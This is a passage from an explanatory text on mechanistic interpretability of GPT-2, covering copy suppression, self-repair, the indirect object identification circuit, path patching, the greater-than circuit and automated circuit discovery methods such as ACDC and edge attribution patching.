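In the team's example, the text is "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict " love" again. The stream at " and" therefore contains a strong prediction of " love", which produces a query that matches the key of " love" earlier in the sentence. Head 10.7 attends there and lowers the score of " love", which makes " war" more likely. Suppose that " love" is half a logit ahead of " war" before the head acts, and the head lowers it by one logit. The odds change from 1.65 to 1 in favour of " love" to 1.65 to 1 in favour of " war". (The numbers are invented.)

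Unlike in induction, the query here depends on the token the model is about to predict rather than the current one, and the output matrix copies with a negative sign.

McDougall and colleagues found both properties in the weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change token scores if it attended fully to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". They then used each token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The best match was the same token's key in 95.7% of cases.

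GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this last result might show only that the head matches similar vectors. But the match was much weaker when the team replaced the prediction in the query with the vector of a token the model had just read.

### How much of the head does this explain?

To measure how much of head 10.7's effect is copy suppression, the team removed everything else it does. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as most likely to come next. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own score. They replaced the rest with averages and measured the KL divergence from GPT-2's normal predictions. With $\overline D$ for the average over many web texts, the share explained is

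$$1-\frac{\overline D_{\mathrm{only\ copy\ suppression\ kept}}}{\overline D_{\mathrm{head's\ direct\ effect\ removed}}}$$

The result was 76.9%, or 82% when measured by the average change in loss. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average. When measured by the absolute change in loss for each token, copy suppression explained only 45%.

Head 10.7 had the highest score, at 76.9%, but the same procedure recovered more than half of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers. A score above 50% is therefore only weak evidence that a head does copy suppression. A stricter test, which recalculated head 10.7's attention using only the predictions in the stream, recovered just 25%. This rose to 61% after the team included related words and fitted two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary.

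The evidence for copy suppression is stronger on the predictions that head 10.7 affects most. The 5% of predictions on which it had the greatest effect accounted for half of its benefit to the model. In a sample of these, 80% met the team's criteria for copy suppression. In one, the text was "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head helped GPT-2 predict "passwords" rather than a third "Adobe". The head can also suppress a related form of a word, such as " prison" after " prisons".

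Head 10.7 improves predictions on average, although it makes them worse almost as often as it makes them better. It may help by reducing overconfidence, as with neuron 2378 in the last layer. McDougall and colleagues measured each head's effect on overconfidence and found that head 10.7 reduces it. But they also report that removing the head's direct effect moved GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, which suggests the opposite, so this benefit is uncertain.

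The team doesn't know why training produces such heads. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. One theory is that this makes each token predict itself, and that the heads correct for it. But weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

### Self-repair

Copy suppression can distort ablation experiments. If a researcher removes a head that predicts a token, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it lowers that token's score by less, which offsets part of the damage. Researchers call such compensation by later components self-repair.

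McDougall and colleagues measured it on sentences that name two people and then have one of them give something to the other. In one, John and Mary go to a store and the text stops after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the answer is "John". The team removed three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. For each later head $c$, let $x_c$ be its direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards. The head's share of self-repair is

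$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

If a head normally lowers the logit difference by 2 but lowers it by only 0.5 after the removal, it contributes 1.5 to the repair, even though its effect is still negative. Head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads, which copy the name more strongly once the name movers are removed, contributed to the rest.

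The 39% figure applies to one task and one set of removed heads, but because of self-repair, any head may matter even if ablating it causes only a small drop. The two suppression heads also compensate for each other, because 11.10 can still suppress a token that 10.7 misses.

The mechanism is also more complicated than the " love" example suggests. The team split the name movers' output into a component along the direction that predicts the name and a remainder, and found that the remainder had slightly more influence on where head 10.7 attended. They don't know what the remainder represents.

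### Successor heads

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that map a token in an ordered sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". They do the same for months and numbers. These heads learn the order in training, so unlike induction heads, they can predict "Tuesday" even if it hasn't appeared earlier in the text.

Gould and colleagues found that successor heads use similar internal features in language models of different architectures and sizes. These include "mod 10" features, which group numbers with the same remainder after division by ten, such as 3, 13 and 23. This suggests that different models learn a similar method of counting, not just separate lists of pairs. The heads also helped the models predict real examples of succession in their training data. But the team calls them polysemantic because they perform other tasks too.

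### Does each head have only one job?

Induction heads do more than copy exact sequences. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that, as the model processed a translation, attended to the word in the original sentence that corresponded to the translation's next word. They also gave the model lines such as "July lion: 0", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, another head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type.

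Both heads passed the random-token test for induction, although the translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads follow one general rule: find something earlier in the text similar to the current token, and predict something similar to what followed it. If so, each head has one job, but the original description of that job was too narrow. The examples are anecdotal, and the team couldn't trace the mechanism in a model that large.

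Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 a negative name mover because it lowered the score of the right name in their task. McDougall and colleagues showed that it lowers the scores of many other tokens too. They also showed that it opposes induction on repeated random text more than any other head in GPT-2 small, and copy suppression explains both findings.

Wang and colleagues found that, in sentences with repeated names, later heads use the output of induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 to locate the name's first appearance, not to predict the token that followed it. The two heads attend as they would in ordinary induction, but their effect on the prediction is different, so a description based only on their behavior on random tokens would miss this use.

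The description of a head can also depend on the method used to study it. In Vig and Belinkov's attention maps, head 11.10 seemed to help predict verbs by attending to the main noun of a phrase, for example from "Germany" back to "prospects". The later studies found that 11.10 suppresses tokens it attends to. If it also suppresses "prospects" in that sentence, it makes GPT-2 less likely to repeat the word and may have little to do with predicting the verb.

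## The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues set out to explain how attention heads in GPT-2 small combine to make one prediction, from the prompt to the score of the next token. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is its indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification.

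A model can identify the indirect object by finding the names in a sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads. These heads and the connections between them form a circuit, a part of the model that carries out one behaviour.

### The task and the baseline

The team generated sentences by filling 15 templates with places, objects and two of 100 English first names, each a single token long. The repeated name could come first or second in the opening clause. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49% and ranked it above the repeated one in 99.3% of sentences.

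The model does worse on some names than these averages suggest. ronakrm's blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested it on all 9 million template sentences in which the repeated name comes first. The model failed for a noticeable share of the names, including "Lisa".

To test which heads GPT-2 needs for the task, the team replaced a head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". These averages preserve the fact that there is a name at a certain position, but not which name it is or whether it has occurred before. Averages over sentences from the task itself would have kept too much information. Every one of those sentences repeats a name, so a head that detects repetition would still signal one after the replacement. Using zeros gave noisy results. The team computed separate averages for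 each template, so that a position always had the same grammatical role.

### Path patching

Removing a head can affect everything after it, so the result doesn't show which later components needed its output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to limit the change to chosen routes. To find out whether head 8.6 affects the query of head 9.9, for example, one would run the model four times:

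1. Run GPT-2 on the original sentence and record every activation.
2. Do the same for a version of the sentence with three random names.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give head 8.6 its activation from the random-name version and hold every other head at its original activation. Record the query that head 9.9 would compute.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded query in head 9.9, and let all later components respond normally.

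The change in logit difference in the last run, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs, measures how much the route matters. Since the other heads stay fixed in the third run, the altered activation can reach head 9.9 only through the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. A "direct" effect in this study can therefore include some processing by feed-forward blocks.

The route can also end at a key, a value or the final residual stream. The team started with routes to the final stream and worked backwards.

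### From the answer back to the names

Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the output at the last token, " to". Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. On average, these heads give 59% of their attention to the right name. The more attention they give to either name, the more they raise its score (correlation above 0.81).

Wang and colleagues call these three heads name movers. To check whether the heads copy names in general, the team took the residual stream at a name's position after the first feed-forward block and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, then by the unembedding matrix. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

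The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so they give the right answer only if they attend to the right name. GPT-2 processes "Mary" before it reaches the second "John", so the vector at "Mary" can't reflect which name will be repeated. The name movers' keys are computed from that vector, so they are unlikely to explain why the heads attend to "Mary". The team therefore looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries.

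Wang and colleagues found four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) that they call S-inhibition heads, because these heads reduce attention to the subject. When the researchers patched the routes from all four heads at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads give about half of their attention to the second "John".

### The token signal and the position signal

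An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from "John" with either of two kinds of information. A token signal would identify the name to avoid, and a position signal would identify the place to avoid, wherever the first "John" is. The team separated them by giving the four heads the outputs they have on altered sentences:

- "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant.
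- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both.

Combinations of these changes gave six conditions, with the following logit differences:

| | Original token signal | Random token signal | Inverted token signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position signal | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
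| Inverted position signal | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

Inverting the token signal halves the logit difference, while inverting the position signal is enough to make GPT-2 prefer "John". The two effects roughly add up:

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,p+0.99\,t$$

In this formula, $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for the inverted one. Its average error is about 7% of the normal logit difference.

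It is less clear what the position signal encodes. When the team used outputs from sentences with a longer opening before the names, the logit difference stayed at 3.57, so the signal doesn't depend on absolute position. Wang and colleagues expect that it mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes it as a signal to avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence. A longer opening wouldn't change that signal either, so this test doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions.

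### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so some earlier head must already have stored the position of the first "John" there. Patching routes into the S-inhibition heads' values pointed to four heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, which the team calls duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. In random text, they also attend to earlier copies of the current token. The other two are the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, which rely on the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 to find and attend to " went", the token after the first "John".

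The team then replaced the outputs of these duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in the other position. This caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8%. These heads therefore supply most of the position signal and little of the token signal. The token signal may come from the residual stream at the second "John", which contains the name from the start.

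Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have less distinct attention patterns and affect the S-inhibition heads' keys. The team suggests that they amplify the position signal. In the order in which GPT-2 uses them, the seven classes are:

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | " went" | First "John" | Marks " went" as following "John" |
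| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | " went" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | " to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | " to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | " to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
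| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | " to" | Varies | Mostly copies names if the name movers are missing |

The circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's heads, but it uses each of them at only one position, so it covers just 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. (The abstract that Wang and colleagues published with the ICLR conference counts 28 heads instead of 26.)

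### Heads that oppose the answer and heads that replace it

The simple rule does not account for two of these classes. The negative name movers attend to "Mary" and lower its score. Wang and colleagues guessed that this reduces the model's loss when it makes a confident mistake, and later research explained the behavior as copy suppression.

The team found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they removed all three known ones at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected it to collapse. Path patching on the damaged model showed that the backup heads, which had a small effect before the removal, now contributed most of the answer. The negative name movers also opposed the answer less, and the effect of head 10.7 became slightly positive.

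The team selected eight of the newly important heads, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names about equally, 11.2 mostly copies "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

A backup head is hard to find by ablation, because removing it from the intact model may change almost nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them. They then rank the heads by the increase:

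$$\mathrm{score}(u)=E(u\mid\text{name movers removed})-E(u)$$

Here $E$ measures how much removing head $u$ changes the next-token scores, with more weight on likely tokens. A backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method doesn't just pick out heads that respond to any disturbance. The test isn't fully independent, because it checks the ranking against Wang and colleagues' list, which also came from comparing heads before and after removing the name movers.

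On the paper's sentences, removing the name mover heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and backup heads together lowered it 1.9 times as much as the sum of the drops from removing each head alone.

### Does dropout explain the backup heads?

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model developed spare heads because of dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that a model doesn't depend on any one of them. Spare heads would be useful to a model that often loses parts of its computation in training.

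Models can compensate for missing parts even when they were trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had trained this way. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered the score of the top token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that token's score.

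This shows that compensation can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have strengthened compensation in GPT-2. Replacing a whole layer is also a cruder change than removing three heads.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads in several families of models and measured the effect on ordinary text. They found compensation in many later layers, including in Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues describe as trained without dropout. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied so much from token to token that removing a useful head sometimes improved the prediction.

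Some of the compensation doesn't involve any other head. Removing a head's output tends to make the final residual stream shorter, so the last layer norm divides by a smaller number and all the remaining scores grow. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to a token's score, the score changes by

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

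As an invented example, suppose a token has a score of 15, of which the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Rescaling should matter less for the names task, where the same 2% would add only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56.

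Rushing and Nanda also doubt that the backup heads are spares. On more varied text, these heads sometimes copy names while the name movers are intact. They also began to copy names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one doing it and making the later ones less likely to repeat it. In support of this, McDougall and colleagues found from the weights that when a name mover copies a name, its output reduces the backup heads' attention to that name. Removing the name movers would remove this effect.

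This account doesn't cover every type of head. Rushing and Nanda have the impression, from what they call anecdotal evidence, that nothing compensates for missing previous-token and induction heads. The account also doesn't explain why training gives several heads the same ability. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would make some redundancy useful.

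### Three tests for a circuit

Because of the backup heads, a circuit can reproduce GPT-2's answers and still omit parts that the model can use. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when every head outside $C$ is fixed at its average output over the three-name sentences. All feed-forward blocks and layer norms stay in place, so the criteria test only the choice of heads.

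The first criterion, faithfulness, requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. The following difference should be small:

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

For the 26 heads it was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same damage. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

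$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, either of which can solve the task alone. A researcher who finds only one of them has a faithful account. But removing that circuit from both the account and the model leaves the account empty, while the model still solves the task with the other circuit.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The team first tried ten random subsets and each whole class of heads, and all the scores were small. They then ran a greedy search, which added one head at a time to maximize the score and found sets scoring up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). One of these sets contained heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from three classes, and the team couldn't interpret such combinations. The most likely explanation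 for the high scores is that GPT-2 can do the task in ways that the circuit doesn't include.

Minimality requires every head to matter in some situation. For each head $v$, there should be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which this difference is large:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is necessary because redundant heads can hide each other's effects. For example, removing S-inhibition head 8.10 after the other three lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's normal value, but removing either backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

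Because the minimality test uses an absolute value, a head can also pass if removing it raises the logit difference. For example, with name movers 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The minimality results also list a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, although the faithfulness result implies about 3.10.

As a baseline, the team built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers and three heads with less distinct patterns. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, making it more faithful than the full circuit. But it was less complete. When the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both it and the model, the model performed much better. The greedy search found similarly large completeness failures in both circuits.

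When Gong and colleagues added the heads their method ranked highest to an incomplete version of the circuit, its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24. Backup heads therefore account for some, but not all, of the missing behaviour.

### Sentences with two repeated names

If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces both names and the one GPT-2 has to complete. As a control, they used the same passages with "John" in the added sentence.

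| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence with the subject ("John") | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence with the indirect object ("Mary") | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone doesn't cause the errors. The errors are what one would expect if GPT-2 relies on repetition, so the circuit led to a correct prediction about new text. However, Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

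When both names are repeated, the simple rule would discard both and leave no answer, but GPT-2 still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 77% of the passages. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and the team doesn't know how the model then reaches an answer.

### What the circuit leaves unexplained

The circuit contains no feed-forward blocks, but GPT-2 can't do the task without them. Removing the first one made the average logit difference negative, so the model favoured the wrong name. This might be expected if the block helps to represent the current token, as the studies of universal neurons suggest. Removing any one of the other blocks had little effect, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The study doesn't identify what these later blocks contribute to the task.

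It also doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads at " to" attend to the second "John". The circuit describes what these heads pass to the name movers, but only part of how they find that information. The team hadn't established how the induction heads produce a position signal, or checked the weights to confirm that the duplicate-token heads copy positions.

Wang and colleagues did only a preliminary analysis of a larger model, GPT-2 medium. A small number of heads again had most of the direct effect on the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name. GPT-2 medium may therefore use a more complicated method than copying a name from where it occurs.

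## Further circuits, automated search and re-tests

The indirect-object circuit consists entirely of attention heads. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied a task in which feed-forward blocks perform much of the computation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a two-digit number above 32.

### Predicting a later year

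The team generated 10,000 such sentences, using 120 nouns for things that last, such as wars and pilgrimages. They left out years that GPT-2 encodes as a single token, such as 1700, because the model never sees those years split in two in normal text. If $Y$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit continuation $y$, the score for a sentence is

$$\sum_{y>Y}p_y-\sum_{y\le Y}p_y$$

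GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on average. The probabilities rose sharply just after the start year and fell 15 to 20 years later, which probably reflects how long wars and dynasties last in the training text.

To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with sentences whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which lowers the score. Feed-forward blocks 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the output. A feed-forward block has no direct access to earlier tokens, so attention has to bring the start year to the last position. Working backwards, the team found six more heads that do this: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. These heads attend to "32", and the logit lens shows that they raise the score of "32" itself.

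Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. This makes sense here because an induction head at the second "17" attends to the token after the first, so these heads alone would make GPT-2 repeat the start year. Blocks 9 and 10 instead raise the scores of all later years, and block 11 mainly raises those of the next 50 or so. Block 8 works mostly through the other blocks. Patching its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, and patching its indirect routes by 39%.

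No single neuron can do the comparison, because a neuron promotes the same years whatever the start year is. Several can do it together if they promote different ranges and activate for different start years. The summed output of just the ten most important neurons in block 10 gives a rough version of "greater than".

The team tested the circuit by giving its routes the original sentence and giving everything else the 01 sentence. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When the team swapped the two sentences, the score fell to −36.6%.

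It is less clear what information the blocks use. When Hanna and colleagues reduced the blocks' inputs to two dimensions, the start years lay in order around a curve. But removing those dimensions hardly changed performance. Removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could find in the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7%. This ordering may therefore have little to do with how GPT-2 makes the comparison.

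The circuit carries over to some similar prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a sentence about a price range. On a list of rising years, it recovered 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% after the team added block 7 and two more heads.

GPT-2 also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it uses the same components and wrongly predicts a later year. After "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, it uses other components and predicts "32". Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and a general understanding of numbers. The blocks could store which years follow which, but GPT-2 still has to detect when to look them up.

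### Heads shared between two tasks

If every task had its own circuit, a complete set of circuits might be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, therefore compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium. One was indirect object identification, for which they found all the main types of head known from GPT-2 small. Head 19.1 had the largest direct effect of any head. Unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, it helps the model by attending to the repeated name and lowering that name's score.

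In the other task, the prompt gives a solved example, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Both tasks require the model to copy one of several candidates from the text. In both, early heads detect a repeated word ("pencil" in the colour task) and later mover heads copy the answer. To find the answer, the mover heads rely on inhibition heads in the name task, which steer them away from the wrong name, and on "content gatherer" heads in the colour task, which collect information about the object in the question. When the researchers blocked the content gatherer heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give.

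Merullo and colleagues selected the most important 2% of heads at each stage of each circuit. The two circuits together contained 32 different heads, 25 of which were in both. The names circuit also included three inhibition heads and head 19.1, and the colours circuit also included three content gatherers.

The three inhibition heads were active in the colours task too, but spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. When the researchers forced these heads and head 19.1 to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

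The intervention required knowing the right answer in advance, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 medium could solve the task unaided. Head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads provide better evidence of reuse. Changing only these heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit.

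An overlap of 78% is harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues argue that such overlap isn't automatic, because the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads with the names circuit in GPT-2 small. But heads 5.5 and 6.9 are on both published lists. Li and Subramani give a stronger reason for caution in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Across six tasks and five models, removing a task's own circuit of heads and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit. Two circuits may therefore overlap because some components matter for almost every task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but less consistent within it.

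### Automating the search

Researchers found these circuits through many rounds of patching by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and feed-forward blocks. Since each component receives the sum of all earlier outputs, every component has an edge to every later one. With separate edges for queries, keys and values, the graph for GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges.

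The user supplies prompts for the task, corrupted versions of them and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the whole graph, and take the component nearest the output.
2. For each edge into that component, replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. If this makes the predictions only slightly worse, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
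4. Repeat with the next component back, until the search reaches the input.

If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current subgraph and $H'$ the subgraph without the edge, ACDC drops the edge when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H')-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, one run kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. These edges covered all five of that circuit's component types. On the names task, an eight-minute run found nine heads, all of which were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found.

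That run missed the negative name movers. ACDC never found these heads when the goal was a large logit difference, because removing a head that lowers the difference always looks like an improvement. With KL divergence it found them only at a very low threshold, along with many heads that aren't in the published circuit. ACDC may have included some of those by mistake, and Wang and colleagues may have missed others, so the published circuit isn't a fully reliable standard for judging ACDC's results.

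To compare settings, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and measured how well ACDC separated edges in the published circuits from all others. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

| Replacement values | What ACDC tries to preserve | Names | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| From corrupted prompts | All next-token probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.869 | 0.853 |
| From corrupted prompts | Performance on the task | 0.589 | 0.461 |
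| Zeros | All next-token probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.539 | 0.701 |
| Zeros | Performance on the task | 0.447 | 0.491 |

The 68-edge circuit came from the setting that scored 0.461 overall, so one good circuit doesn't show that a setting works well at other thresholds. Zeros can also work better than corrupted prompts. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros, but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted prompts.

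The circuit ACDC finds can also depend on the order in which it tests edges. If either of two edges is enough for the task, ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer, an order that has no meaning in the model. On the names task, the resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. When removed edges were set to zero, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and had 302 in common.

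### Estimating all the edges at once

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. If $L$ is the measure of performance and $e$ is what an edge carries, then

$$L(e_{\mathrm{corrupted}})-L(e_{\mathrm{clean}})\approx(e_{\mathrm{corrupted}}-e_{\mathrm{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

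The derivative, taken at the clean value, measures how performance responds to a tiny change in the edge, and the formula assumes that a large change has a proportional effect. The method, edge attribution patching, computes the clean and corrupted values in two forward passes and the derivatives for all edges in one backward pass. It then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

It can't use KL divergence as its measure. The unmodified model has a divergence of zero from itself, which is the minimum, so every derivative there is zero and all edges would get the same score.

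Edge attribution patching matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, which was surprising because its estimates of patching effects are poor. In a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large. The curves for the worst cases show that the effect can level off as an edge moves toward its corrupted value, whereas the formula extrapolates from the initial rate of change. For example, if moving an edge a tenth of the way changes the logit difference by 0.2, the formula predicts a total change of 2, but the true change might be 1.

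One remedy is to run ACDC on the smaller graph left by the estimates, which improved the match in the documentation model. Another is integrated gradients, which combines derivatives from several points between the two values. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this makes the resulting circuits more faithful.

Agreement with a published circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit is faithful. On the normalised scale in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports such scores for circuits that edge attribution patching found in GPT-2, each with 5% of the edges. A circuit found on sentences where the indirect object comes first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John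 gave a drink to") scored −0.12 on those sentences, even lower than the 0.20 it scored on sentences with the names in the other order.

### Dormant pathways

Other researchers look inside a component for the direction that carries a piece of information, then patch only that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't use the direction.

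Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the activations of a feed-forward block's neurons on two prompts, and $v$ a direction of length one. Patching $v$ from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$a_B'=a_B+\big((a_A-a_B)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Suppose $v$ is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, $v=(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$. The activations differ between the prompts along $v_1$, but the output weights ignore that direction. Along $v_2$, the activations don't differ, but a change there would affect the output. With $\delta$ for the difference along $v_1$, the patched activation is

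$$a_B'=a_B+\frac{\delta}{2}\,(v_1+v_2)$$

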